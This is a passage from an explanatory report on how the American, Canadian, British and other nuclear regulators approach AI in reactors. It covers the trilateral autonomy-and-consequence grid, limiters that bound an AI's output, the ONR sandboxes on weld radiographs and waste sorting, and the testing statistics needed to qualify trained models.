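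NRC staff have acknowledged the difficulty. Dennis told the February 2025 event that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough" for AI, but that verifying whether a system was explainable and interpretable enough to meet them was more nuanced. The same lack of guidance led to Dennis's September warning about judging whether an application is complete. Drawing on the tabletop exercise, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) concluded that applicants are more thorough when they know the criteria in advance.

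SwRI's three questions also don't address whether the NRC would ever review the AI. At the May 2026 meeting, participants discussed what "regulatory hook" the agency has for overseeing condition monitoring on equipment that is not safety-related. The NRC's summary records only that the agency is preparing for applications that use monitoring to satisfy its requirements. Even if the guides fit AI well, a plant that monitors an ordinary pump for commercial reasons may never need to submit such an application.

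The industry sees flexibility as a strength. At the 2024 workshop, the Nuclear Energy Institute argued for a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while ensuring safety and transparency. A regulation that requires only a result can outlast several generations of technology, and it holds AI to the same standard as the person or conventional program it replaces. Dennis thinks companies considering AI for a regulated function in the near term can start from the safety and engineering principles the NRC already uses to license plants.

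This is a strong argument against writing a new AI regulation now, and the working group's ranking is consistent with it, but it is a poor argument against writing guidance. Regulatory guides do not bind licensees, so a clear guide would not make a flexible rule any less flexible. Flexible rules make guides more necessary, because a regulation that requires only a result gives applicants little idea of how to prove that a model achieves it.

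The finding on regulations may also need updating. SwRI assessed the rules in force in 2024, before the NRC adopted Part 53 or proposed Part 57. The July 2026 package is another 553 pages, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). New provisions could remove some of the old assumptions about people or introduce others. The NRC's AI pages mention no plan to repeat the assessment.

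## What do the US, Canadian and British regulators agree on?

In March 2022 the American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators (the NRC, CNSC and ONR) began sharing what they knew about new technologies, and they soon found that all three wanted to work on AI, according to the CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. That November they formed a working group with a policy officer from Canada, an inspector of electrical and control equipment from Britain and a data scientist from the United States (Churchill, 2024, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*).

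CNSC, ONR and NRC published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* on 5 September 2024. The paper sets out principles for AI developers, licensees and regulators. ONR, the British regulator, called it the first set of AI principles that nuclear regulators from different countries had written together, in *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector*.

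According to a disclaimer at the front, the trilateral paper is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three regulators. The World Nuclear News headline "Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector" therefore overstates its status. A licensee cannot cite the paper as an accepted method, as it could a regulatory guide. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others may still assess a similar use themselves and refuse it. They promise only to harmonise their approaches "to the extent practicable".

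### Sorting uses by consequence and autonomy

The paper sorts AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how much the AI does without a person. It uses the NRC's levels to classify autonomy, grouping Levels 1 and 2 together and Levels 3 and 4 together.

| | A person decides, with the AI's help | The AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1: the most freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time to step in, so the plant must keep the model up to date |
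| Failure could have a significant effect | Region 3: people can check the output before using it, and must do so thoroughly | Region 4: there may be no time to check, so the AI must work or a more robust system must contain its failure |

Region 3 and Region 4 differ in how much time people have to check the AI's output. An engineer can spend a week checking an AI-drafted maintenance plan for the emergency pumps, but nobody has time to check a valve movement that takes effect within a second. Checking time is a more useful test than who formally makes the decision, because a plant can measure how long a proper check takes.

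A document assistant belongs in Region 1 as long as staff read the approved procedure it finds. If a control room crew relied on its answers during an emergency, it would move to Region 3.

A program that advises on turbine maintenance also starts in Region 1, but the regulators warn that a similar program could affect reactor safety without touching any safety-related equipment. In their example, an AI system looks for maintenance that the plant could cut. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip more often, and those trips can trip the reactor, which puts extra demands on its safety systems. The turbine program would move to Region 2 if it rescheduled the work itself, and to Region 3 if it gave advice on the emergency pumps.

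A trained model that controls the feedwater belongs in Region 4 because it could leave the steam generators short of water before an operator checked what it was doing.

The regulators don't directly address whether a plant should count its protection system when it judges the consequences of the controller failing. However, their description of Region 4 includes systems whose failures are contained by other equipment, which suggests that a plant should judge the consequences before it counts that equipment. This is also the safer reading. Otherwise, an applicant could put the controller in a lower category, Region 2, by arguing that the reactor's protection system would cope with a loss of feedwater, even though the controller might overwork that system.

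The grid omits how easily a failure would be detected. Adelard, a safety consultancy working for ONR, added this factor in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026). The *Route Map* rates a failure with a minor effect on safety functions as low risk if monitors or staff would detect it easily, and as medium risk if they wouldn't. For a failure with a significant effect, the rating rises from medium to high if it would be hard to detect. The higher ratings would apply to the plausible wrong answers that SwRI warned about.

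### Existing engineering comes first

The CNSC, ONR and NRC expect a licensee to start from the nuclear standards it already uses, which were not written for AI. For example, no standard covers an AI system that helps control room operators make decisions, but there are standards for control rooms, software safety and classifying equipment. The licensee would apply those, identify where they do not fit a trained model, and add protective measures to fill the gaps. An annex to the paper lists dozens of standards and guides that might apply, most of them for conventional equipment and software.

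One of the engineering principles is to use the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse how it fails. The regulators accept that this will sometimes rule out AI. A licensee that proposes a neural network should therefore expect to explain why a fixed formula would not be enough.

The benefits of AI can still justify some risk. For example, workers handle radioactive material by hand in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. If an AI-driven machine did this instead, the chance of it damaging the cabinet might be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid. For other uses, failure may be so serious that the regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify.

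### People who may have to take over

Reactor operators trust their instruments because the instruments are predictable and a second gauge will usually reveal a faulty one. Operators can also memorise the logic of a control circuit and recognise when it malfunctions, but they can't do that with a neural network. The regulators worry that operators will trust the AI too much (automation bias), but also that they will second-guess everything it does.

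The regulators advise designers to plan the handover of control in both directions. Designers need to decide how the operator or the AI will recognise that a person should take over, how control will pass, and when the AI may have it back. The return to AI control is easy to neglect, but if an operator has moved the feedwater valve by hand and the AI then resumes from its own last setting, the valve could jump.

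Each job given to a machine creates a monitoring job for a person, who needs training and information to do it. The paper suggests displays that show the AI's uncertainty, alarms for questionable performance, and minimum qualifications for staff whose work AI supports. It doesn't set a test for whether these measures keep a person able to step in. The regulators don't say who is responsible for what the machine does, but they expect the answer to affect operator licensing.

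### Putting a simple system around the AI

The paper's most practical advice is about how the AI connects to the rest of the plant. The regulators recommend clear boundaries around the AI component, conventional limits on its inputs and outputs, and isolation from other systems.

A hypothetical feedwater controller shows how this could work. The plant keeps its conventional controller, which calculates a flow setting u₀. The AI may only propose a correction, a. A limiter, which is a simple device with fixed rules, cuts the correction to at most b in either direction, so the valve receives

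u = u₀ + max(−b, min(a, b))

If b is 3% of full flow, a proposed increase of 2% passes unchanged, but one of 40% is cut to 3%. If the sensor readings fall outside the range the model was trained on, another fixed rule discards the AI's proposal and uses u₀ alone. A separate protection system, with its own sensors, still trips the reactor if the water level gets too low, and the AI has no connection that would let it change the level at which this happens.

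With the limiter, the licensee has to show that the plant stays safe under any correction between −3% and +3%, however badly the model behaves. It doesn't have to show that the model gives an acceptable answer for every combination of readings the plant might produce. Engineers already know how to analyze the effects of a bounded correction, and they can thoroughly test the limiter's few fixed rules.

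The regulators describe this as placing trust in the wider architecture instead of the AI component. They acknowledge that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, so they need an approach like this. If every output that the limiter allows is safe, the safety argument can be made without that number. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) says more bluntly that it is very unlikely anyone could build enough confidence in the AI itself, so a licensee would mainly have to justify the system around it.

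The licensee still has to consider how the corrections change over time. A model whose corrections swung between −3% and +3% every few seconds would stay within its limits but might make the water level oscillate. Adelard also points out that a random number generator with bounded outputs would pass the same safety test. The licensee therefore has to show that the AI does something useful better than conventional equipment could.

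The limiter acts on every correction, whereas the protection system acts only when something has gone wrong, so it matters how often the AI triggers the protection system. Suppose that system fails once in every 10,000 demands. If the AI causes one demand a year, an unprotected event is likely about once in 10,000 years. If it causes 20 a year, an unprotected event is likely about once in 500 years. Relying on a trip to contain the AI therefore still requires knowing something about the AI's reliability, unless other limits keep it from reaching the trip point.

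The regulators also suggest dividing an AI system into modules that each do one job, so that engineers can trace a fault to one module without disturbing the others. They warn against putting a module to a new use without reassessing it. For example, a camera system trained to spot fires in an ordinary auxiliary building may perform differently in a room full of safety-related equipment. This advice is hard to apply to large language models, which use a single network for many tasks.

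*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar architecture to a hypothetical inspection robot in a nuclear storage facility. A simple controller supervises the robot as it patrols. If radiation passes one threshold, the controller slows the robot, and if it passes a higher one, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. The controller ignores operator commands in both modes. Its rules are simple enough that the researchers could use mathematical tools to examine every state the modelled controller can reach, which no one could do by testing a large neural network.

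### Where bounding stops working

The robot can safely stop because nothing else depends on its moving. Tripping a reactor, which stops the chain reaction, is also a safe response to many faults. But the fuel keeps producing heat after a trip, so a system that controls the cooling cannot safely switch off. If AI ran the cooling and a monitor found it unreliable, something else would have to take over.

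A conventional controller could take over if the plant had one. Adelard expects that plants often won't, because a plant that could use conventional software for the job would probably have done so from the start. The job would then fall to a person, who might not have done it for months and would be starting in the middle of a fault the AI couldn't handle. The CNSC, ONR and NRC acknowledge that conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of some AI failures. For such uses, they can only hope that someone will develop better ways to verify AI.

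Bounding also works best when the output is simple. Engineers can cap a valve position, but no equivalent limit would catch written advice with "open" in place of "close". Long sequences of actions are also hard to bound, because each step may be within its limits while the combination is dangerous. Adelard doubts that anyone could list all the safe sequences for a fully autonomous system, so a monitor could react only when the plant entered an unsafe state. Design work is easier because engineers can simulate each of the AI's proposals and discard the bad ones, so even an AI that is usually wrong may be useful.

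Checking inputs poses a similar problem. A fixed rule can check whether a temperature is within range, but checking whether a camera image resembles the training data usually takes another trained model, which has the same weaknesses as the first. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such checks and against treating an AI's own confidence score as a probability.

Tight limits also reduce the benefit of using AI. If a 3% correction saves too little to pay for the system, the plant has a commercial reason to ask for 10%. It would need a new safety analysis each time it widened the limit.

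### Retraining in an industry that changes slowly

Besides data drift, the regulators warn of model drift, in which the model no longer describes how the equipment behaves. They recommend automatic monitoring for both and expect AI to need more frequent maintenance than conventional software. Retraining, the usual remedy, can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to the new data.

Retraining is harder to check than an ordinary software update. Engineers can usually show that a correction to conventional software doesn't affect its other functions. Adelard warns that retraining can change a model's answers in cases unrelated to the reason for the update, so the licensee has to retest much more of the model. Adelard would limit models that keep learning in service to uses where the plant could tolerate anything they might learn to do.

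Participants in a British trial of AI regulation were slightly less strict. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), not every change requires full revalidation, and licensees should have a proportionate way to decide how much of the validation to repeat.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the design limits the size of the model's corrections. The argument that the plant is safe under any correction of up to 3% still holds after retraining, because it doesn't depend on the model. The licensee would need to test whether the new version is still useful and how often it triggers other protections. Without a limit, retraining would call the whole safety argument into question again.

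The regulators admit that the speed of AI development is "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry. They think the industry is unlikely to agree on AI standards soon, and recommend existing nuclear standards as a starting point until it does. They don't discuss how often a plant should update a model, or how long it may keep one that the supplier no longer supports. Although they don't say so, their advice on architecture implies that a plant could partly address this difference in pace by leaving the limiter and protection system unchanged for decades while replacing the model every year or two.

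### Documenting the case for safety

A safety case is a licensee's written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The regulators want the safety case for an AI system to be clear to its users and developers as well as to the regulator. The safety case should explain how the AI might fail, whether its data are adequate, and how the rest of the system would respond to a failure.

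This is a lot to ask, given that the same paper warns that AI may fail in unexpected ways and that the causes may be hard to find. The regulators also consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. Limits on the output help with this as well, because the licensee can describe the effect of a failure without predicting its cause. For the feedwater controller, the worst result at any moment is a correction that is wrong by a known amount, whether the cause is poor data, a programming error or tampering by an attacker. This no longer holds if the attacker can also change the limiter, so the plant has to protect that simple device at least as carefully as the AI.

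### How much they agreed, and who has used it

The three regulators agreed on a general approach, largely because it extends principles they already shared, such as simplicity and independent layers of defence. Churchill, of the CNSC, said the regulators saw AI as similar to earlier innovations, which the industry had managed by building them into suitable engineered systems.

The three regulators left out details they might have disagreed on because their legal systems differ. The paper doesn't define a "significant" effect on safety, or state how accurate a model must be, how much data it needs or how often it may fail. A company designing the feedwater controller would learn that it should limit the AI's output, but not how wide the limit could be or what evidence would persuade a regulator to accept it.

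The regulators also say very little about large language models. They include them in their description of AI and mention conversational assistants when they discuss trust, but give no specific advice on invented answers or on software that behaves differently when a user rephrases a question. This omission was minor in 2024, but it matters more now that document assistants are the most common use of AI in American plants.

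Outside researchers wrote in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) that nuclear regulators recognised the need to govern AI but had taken few concrete measures. They considered the NRC's 2023 strategic plan the most significant guidance available.

The trilateral paper has had the most visible influence in Britain. ONR reprinted the four-region grid to explain its latest trial, which aimed to move gradually from uses with low autonomy and minor consequences towards the centre of the grid. Adelard based its own risk ratings on the grid and made sure that ONR could still use the four regions to decide how strict to be. Adelard also used the paper's advice on bounding to set out an order of deployment. Plants would start with minimal-risk uses, such as maintenance predictions and chat assistants, and then try controllers with hard limits. They would leave systems that are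 hard to bound, and those whose failure would seriously affect safety, until there was more experience.

The paper has had fewer visible results in North America. In November 2026 the NRC still featured it on its website but listed no guidance for licensees based on it. Churchill reported in December 2024 that the three regulators were considering a second paper, perhaps on remote operation, robotics or security, but the NRC doesn't mention one on its page.

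Bounding has also come up in wider international work. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in a later project discussed "AI safety envelopes" and concluded that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough for uses with more serious consequences.

By April 2026 there was some support for the approach. ONR, summarising research it had commissioned, reported signs that a suitable architecture might let licensees demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. But it said nobody had yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences.

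## What are regulators outside the United States doing on their own?

Since 2020, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has commissioned two rounds of research on AI and run two trials with industry. It has not written a rule on AI, and under British law it may not need one. Most of that law sets safety goals and lets the dutyholder, the company responsible for a nuclear site, choose how to meet them.

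### Goal-setting law and the safety case

A dutyholder must reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost in money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. If C is the cost of a measure and B is the value of the harm it would prevent, the dutyholder may leave the measure out only when

C > D × B

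where D is some factor greater than 1. ONR sets no fixed value for D. In a hypothetical example, an alarm that detects drift in an AI model costs £300,000 and would prevent harm worth £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but the dutyholder might still have to install it, because a cost of three times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. Some risks are also too high to tolerate, whatever it would cost to reduce them.

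The dutyholder argues in a safety case that it has met this duty. ONR's inspectors judge the argument using ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and more detailed technical guides, which do not bind the dutyholder. The inspectors also look for established good practice. In April 2026 ONR wrote that good practice for AI in the nuclear sector was still emerging and had not yet been validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. A dutyholder that proposes AI can therefore choose its own method but has few accepted examples to cite.

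An American licensee usually starts from a method the NRC already accepts. If the method in a guide relies on a qualified examiner to read every radiograph (X-ray image) of a weld, a licensee that wants to use software instead has to persuade NRC staff to accept the change. A British dutyholder starts from the hazard, in this case a leak through a bad weld, and argues that its software, staff and other checks together control it. The two systems are closer in practice, since American guides aren't binding and British inspectors also have guides.

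British policy expects the argument for a computer in a safety system to have two "legs". One is production excellence, meaning evidence that developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. The other is a separate, thorough assessment of the finished system. Adelard found in its 2026 report on the characteristics of AI that AI weakens both. Engineers can't trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained model, good practice for training one isn't settled, and independent assessors can do little with the model except test it. Adelard suggested in an accompanying route map that ONR consider replacing the two legs with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence.

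### Arguing for software that reads radiographs

In ONR's latest trial, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station explored a case of this kind. A radiographer now examines images of welds for defects such as pores and places where the metal did not fuse. Under the proposal, one AI model would separate images with defects from those without, and another would flag the defects that needed action. A radiographer would review every flagged image but only a sample of the rest.

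The participants used a mock safety case with three main claims:

1. the requirements for the system are sufficiently defined;
2. the system meets them at the start;
3. the system will continue to meet them.

To define the requirements, the dutyholder has to balance false alarms, which cause extra work, against missed defects, which create a safety risk. The companies aimed for the current industry standard, which is a 90% probability of detecting defects that need action, demonstrated with 95% confidence.

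A fairly small test can demonstrate this. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of finding all of *n* independent defects would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 29. A system therefore passes if it finds all the defects in a test of 29. To pass with one miss, it needs a test of at least 46 defects.

The test defects must also resemble those in real welds. Good manufacturing makes real defects scarce, so ONR advised developers to consider early whether artificial images or data from other applications would be suitable. The companies trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the tests can't show how often the software would raise a false alarm about a sound weld.

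Even a system that meets the standard can miss defects. Suppose 1,000 images include ten defects that need action and the software misses one. If a radiographer checks a random 5% of the cleared images, the chance of finding the missed defect is 5%. Over time, sampling may show that the software is getting worse, but it gives little protection against a particular bad weld, so the safety case would have to rely on other layers of defence.

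ALARP also bears on whether a radiographer should still read every image. If the software and the radiographer each found 90% of the defects, and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 99%. To stop having radiographers read every image, the dutyholder would need to show that the cost of doing so was grossly disproportionate to the improvement in detection. ONR's report puts the benefit of the software at about £20 million for a typical new plant, and much of that would presumably disappear if radiographers still read every image.

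### What the research and trials found

ONR's first study, Adelard's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021, catalogued by ONR as RRR-121), looked at whether ONR's existing principles would work for AI. It found the principles strong but concluded that the supporting guidance needed interpretation and further reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI. The American gap assessment reached much the same conclusion three years later, although US regulation is more prescriptive.

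Adelard recommended that ONR build an AI framework on its existing principles, develop approaches to system architecture and data, engage with standards bodies, and help industry build its skills. Adelard's plan has three phases, and the first, identifying gaps, should take one to two years. But in March 2026, almost five years after the first study, Adelard judged the industry was still early in that phase. The second phase includes updating ONR's principles and accepting the first AI systems for less demanding uses. The third, which has a horizon of three to ten years, includes AI in control rooms.

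The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency ran their first regulatory sandbox in 2023, in which regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal without making a formal decision on it. Their paper *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the sandbox as the first in the nuclear industry anywhere. One of its two cases used AI and plant data to support claims about structural integrity, and the other used AI to control a robot in a glovebox.

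In the glovebox discussion, participants asked whether the robot's arms could push harder than the box could withstand, and whether the system had a safe state. They also asked whether the robot might reshape the nuclear material or introduce a substance that slows neutrons, either of which could help start a chain reaction. One suggestion was to have the AI first learn from an operator, then work under supervision, and only later act alone.

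The two regulators concluded that companies should compare AI with conventional technology and introduce it in phases. They also advised that when companies move a system to a new operation, they should assume its existing training data are no longer adequate. In April 2024 ONR reported that dutyholders had begun to use AI, but not to perform critical safety or security functions in the civil nuclear sector.

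The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, according to ONR (2026). It covered only models that perform a single task, learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Besides the weld radiographs, participants considered two uses in waste management:

- **Sludge:** A camera films drops of radioactive sludge, and software estimates the sludge's strength from how the drops deform. It advises an operator how far to fill a storage skip. The target was to be right about at least two drops in every set of three, but the developers had not yet created the training data.
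- **Sorting:** Software identifies particular waste items by sight, and a conventional gamma detector checks their radioactivity. This would help to separate intermediate-level waste from less radioactive material.

The existing manual sorting process puts no items in the wrong category, whereas the software's detection performance was about 80%. The gamma detector may not catch what the software misses because, as ONR describes the design, it checks the items the software has identified. It would expose a false alarm but might never examine an item the software overlooked. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million, which gives the developers a strong reason to solve this problem.

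ONR found no fundamental reason why any of these concepts would be incompatible with British regulation. But it said approval would depend on the detailed design, and that an independent team would assess any real application. The finding is also narrow, since all the software analysed images and none of it would operate a reactor.

ONR also concluded that goal-setting regulation can accommodate AI better than rules-based systems. The sandbox is weak evidence for this, because nobody tested the same proposal under both approaches or had to decide whether a finished safety case was good enough. The project also stated that it aimed to accelerate the use of AI, and a government fund for regulators' AI projects paid for it.

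A dutyholder that buys AI remains legally accountable for it, so it needs people who can judge the supplier's work. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says such skills are limited in the nuclear sector. Suppliers may also be reluctant, for commercial reasons, to share evidence about their models and training data. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as experience accumulates, which may require companies to design their facilities so that they can change the controls later.

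### Adelard's framework

Adelard's 2026 framework covers the whole "AI-modulated system", including the model, training data, operators, suppliers and connected equipment. Adelard avoided the common term "AI-enabled" because it implies that adding AI has a benefit, which may be unproven.

The framework has four levels of autonomy. At the information level, software retrieves or displays facts. At the advice level, it suggests an action that a person must actively accept. At the limited control level, it can take narrow actions, such as moving one valve. At the full autonomy level, it can plan sequences of actions across several systems. Adelard separates information from advice by whether the software suggests an action, which is easier to apply than the NRC's test of whether it "could" affect safety. Adelard recommends testing assurance methods on the first three levels before attempting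 full autonomy.

For each hazard, the dutyholder can make one of three claims. The examples below are illustrative.

| Claim | Example | What the dutyholder must show |
|---|---|---|
| The system can tolerate a failure of the AI | AI adjusts a setting within fixed limits | Every possible output is safe |
| Something else will prevent the harm | AI proposes a design, which engineers test in a simulation | The check detects errors, and someone or something can act in time |
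| The AI could cause harm, but it prevents or reduces greater risks | A robot does a job that exposes workers to radiation | The overall risk is tolerable and ALARP |

A dutyholder making the argument about greater risks has to count the danger of recovering from a failure. Suppose a manual job exposes a worker to 2 millisieverts of radiation, and retrieving a failed robot exposes a worker to 10. The robot reduces the average dose only if it fails in fewer than one job in five (2 ÷ 10). This kind of trade-off fits less easily into the American 50.59 review, where a single "yes" answer means the licensee needs NRC approval, even if the change reduces risk elsewhere.

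Adelard also distinguishes the conditions in which a system is safe from those in which it is effective. For example, a feedwater controller with tight limits may be safe in unusual plant conditions but give useless corrections. Normal operation should therefore stay within conditions where the system is both safe and effective. These conditions are hard to map for AI because a model can make isolated errors well inside the range where it usually works.

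Where people supervise the AI, the dutyholder has to plan how they will notice a problem, confirm that it is an error, find the cause, limit the harm and correct the system. Adelard warns that companies often add a person as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. It says operators need to be able to do the AI's task themselves or with conventional tools. Adelard also notes that companies may adopt AI partly to employ less skilled and cheaper staff, which may conflict with this need.

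The framework organises a safety case but doesn't set a threshold for accepting one. Adelard lists 11 subjects for further research, including how operators can detect AI errors and what testing can establish. The work is commissioned research, so it doesn't bind ONR or the companies ONR regulates.

### Canada

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) publishes regulatory documents that contain requirements and guidance. The requirements bind a company when they form part of the basis for its licence. A licensee may depart from the guidance but should explain how its alternative meets the requirements. The CNSC could add a requirement on AI to these documents without waiting for a new law.

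The CNSC's most prominent publication on AI is the 2024 trilateral paper, which created no requirements. The CNSC and the NRC also contributed to Britain's 2023 sandbox. It is unclear whether the CNSC has commissioned a study like RRR-121 of its own rules, or published separate expectations for AI in Canadian plants.

### Joint international work

The NRC, the French regulator ASNR, and GRS, a German technical safety organisation, are developing a method for regulators to introduce and evaluate software that analyses language, with a case study from each organisation. In November 2026 the NRC still described the resulting paper as future work.

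The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which describes current uses and gives advice on managing AI throughout its life, handling data, explaining outputs and designing the human interface. Another document, on safety and security, was still in preparation in April 2026. ONR said in its funding proposal for the second sandbox that it chairs this work.

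Britain's first sandbox also helped lead to an international version. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reported that ONR and the Environment Agency were exploring the idea with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). The NEA later organised its first "RegLab" on AI, and ONR drew on RegLab practice when it designed the second British sandbox.

| Project | What it has produced | Does it bind anyone? |
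|---|---|---|
| US, French and German work on language software | A method and paper, still in development in November 2026 | No |
| IAEA work on deploying AI | Published guidance, with a further document in preparation in April 2026 | No |
| NEA RegLab | An international sandbox on AI and a process that others can adapt | No |

### Has any nuclear regulator adopted a binding rule on AI?

Neither ONR's work nor these international projects have produced a binding requirement specifically for AI in nuclear plants. ONR's list of documents that participants in its second sandbox found informative includes no binding nuclear rule on AI from any country. ONR was not surveying foreign law, however, so the list is only indirect evidence that no such rule exists. It is unclear whether the nuclear regulators of France, Finland, South Korea, Japan or China have adopted one.

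South Korea's AI Basic Act, which covers AI across the economy and has been in force since January 2026, classifies AI used in the safe management and operation of nuclear facilities as "high-impact". Businesses that provide such AI must, among other duties, manage risks and arrange human oversight. The national legislature passed the Act, so it is not a technical requirement written by the nuclear regulator.

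## What evidence would show that an AI system is safe enough for a reactor?

Regulators accept conventional safety software mainly on evidence of how engineers designed and checked it, and only partly on test results. Much of the design evidence is missing for a trained model, so regulators have to rely more on tests. Enough tests can support a modest claim about a model's reliability, but reactor protection requires much stronger claims.

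### How engineers qualify conventional safety software

Suppose a program must trip the reactor when the water in a steam generator gets too low. Engineers first write a requirement that the program must send a trip signal within one second of the level falling below 17%. They turn this into a design and then into code, verifying at each stage that the new work matches the stage before. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the level with 17%. Engineers then validate the finished system by testing whether it does its job, including whether a trip at 17% comes early enough to protect the fuel.

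Appendix B to Part 50 requires this kind of control for safety-related designs. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to verify a design: reviewing it, repeating its calculations by another method, and testing the product under the worst conditions expected in service. The checkers must not have worked on the design. Ideally they also have their own managers and budget, so that nobody can press them to approve late or expensive work. The plant then controls which version is in use and verifies every change as thoroughly as the original.

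Diversity protects against errors that these checks miss. Four identical channels can tolerate a broken wire in one, but a programming error would affect all four at once, which is called a common-cause failure. A plant can guard against this with a second system that works differently, for example by measuring another quantity or using circuits without software.

### Which steps fail for a trained model

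Al Rashdan's team at Idaho National Laboratory applied these steps to two uses of computer vision: reading analogue gauges and watching for fires. They assumed the worst case, in which the AI replaces a safety-related or risk-significant system.

The first difficulty is that nobody can break down a clear requirement such as "detect any fire" into rules about pixels, so the training images determine what the model treats as a fire. Al Rashdan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on pictures of fires that often include a firefighter. The model may report firefighters as fires. Tests on similar pictures would not reveal the mistake, because the firefighter and the fire would nearly always appear together.

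Verification fails next because, as Adelard warned, engineers can't trace a requirement to one part of the model. They can still verify the code that runs the model, for example by checking that it multiplies and adds correctly. The Idaho team suggests compensating with tools that show which features of an image led to a decision. These tools could expose the firefighter error, but only in the images that someone examined.

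Independent reviewers have to rely mainly on testing, so they need data that the developers have not used. Diversity is also harder to achieve. Two companies may build separate fire detectors from the same public images, or start from the same public model for extracting features, and both detectors may then miss the same fire. If the training and test images overlap, the test results will look better than they should.

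### How many tests are enough?

A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. If a system fails on any one demand with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still plausible after n successes, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Dividing 3 by the number of tests completed without a failure gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure probability. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The British weld trial's test of 29 defects uses the same formula.

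| Failure probability to rule out | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A developer whose model fails once in 3,000 test demands can extend the test to about 4,700 demands. But if the developer corrects the model, the count has to restart, because the corrected model is a different, untested one.

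Plants cannot accumulate this many demands from operating experience. If each of the 94 US reactors placed one demand a year on a trained trip system, the fleet would take about 32 years to produce 3,000 demands and 319 years to produce 30,000. Nobody would install an unproven trip system or cause real accidents to collect the data, so engineers have to simulate almost all the demands.

### Why simulated demands must resemble real ones

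The 3/n rule assumes that the test demands are a random sample of those the system will face. Suppose small steam leaks cause 1 in 100 real demands and the model fails on all of them, so its failure probability is at least 1 in 100. If the test designers left out small leaks, the model could pass 30,000 simulated demands and appear at least 100 times more reliable than it is. A random sample of 3,000 demands would include about 30 small leaks, and the model would fail on all of them.

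The demands must also be independent. A simulator can produce 10,000 readings from a single accident, but these count as roughly one demand, because each reading follows from the one before. Engineers need to vary the cause of the accident, the reactor's power, the age of the fuel and the equipment already out of service.

The simulator may be wrong. If developers train and test a model with the same physics program, an error in that program affects both, and the model may pass its tests by learning to recognise simulated leaks that differ from real ones. Experiments and records of past events can help engineers check the simulator, but running more simulations cannot. Beyond some point, uncertainty about the simulator therefore matters more than the number of simulations.

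Pairing the AI with a conventional system reduces the number of tests needed. If each system fails on 1 demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail on 1 demand in 10,000. The developer then needs about 300 successful tests of the AI instead of 30,000. But if both systems read the same level sensors, one fault could defeat both, and the licensee could not multiply the two probabilities.

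### What retraining does to earlier evidence

A model's test results apply only to the version that passed. Al Rashdan and colleagues treat substantial retraining as a design change that the plant must control. They also want developers to show that a model gives consistent results after retraining on the same images, but in 2021 researchers were still studying how to do this.

Some later evidence is encouraging. In *Deep Learning Analysis of Acoustical Signatures* (2026), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory compared ways of analysing acoustic signals. Deep networks and simpler methods both gave consistent results when the training data or starting conditions changed slightly. For some sensors, only the deep network achieved 100% performance.

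These results are useful for equipment monitoring but provide less evidence about rare failures. If retraining raised a model's failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.09 percentage points, which a study of ordinary performance would probably miss.

Developers can rerun the simulated tests on each new version. But if they keep choosing the version that does best on the same 3,000 demands, they gradually fit the model to the test. For each update, an independent team would need to keep a new set of demands hidden from the developers.

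### The precedent from 2000

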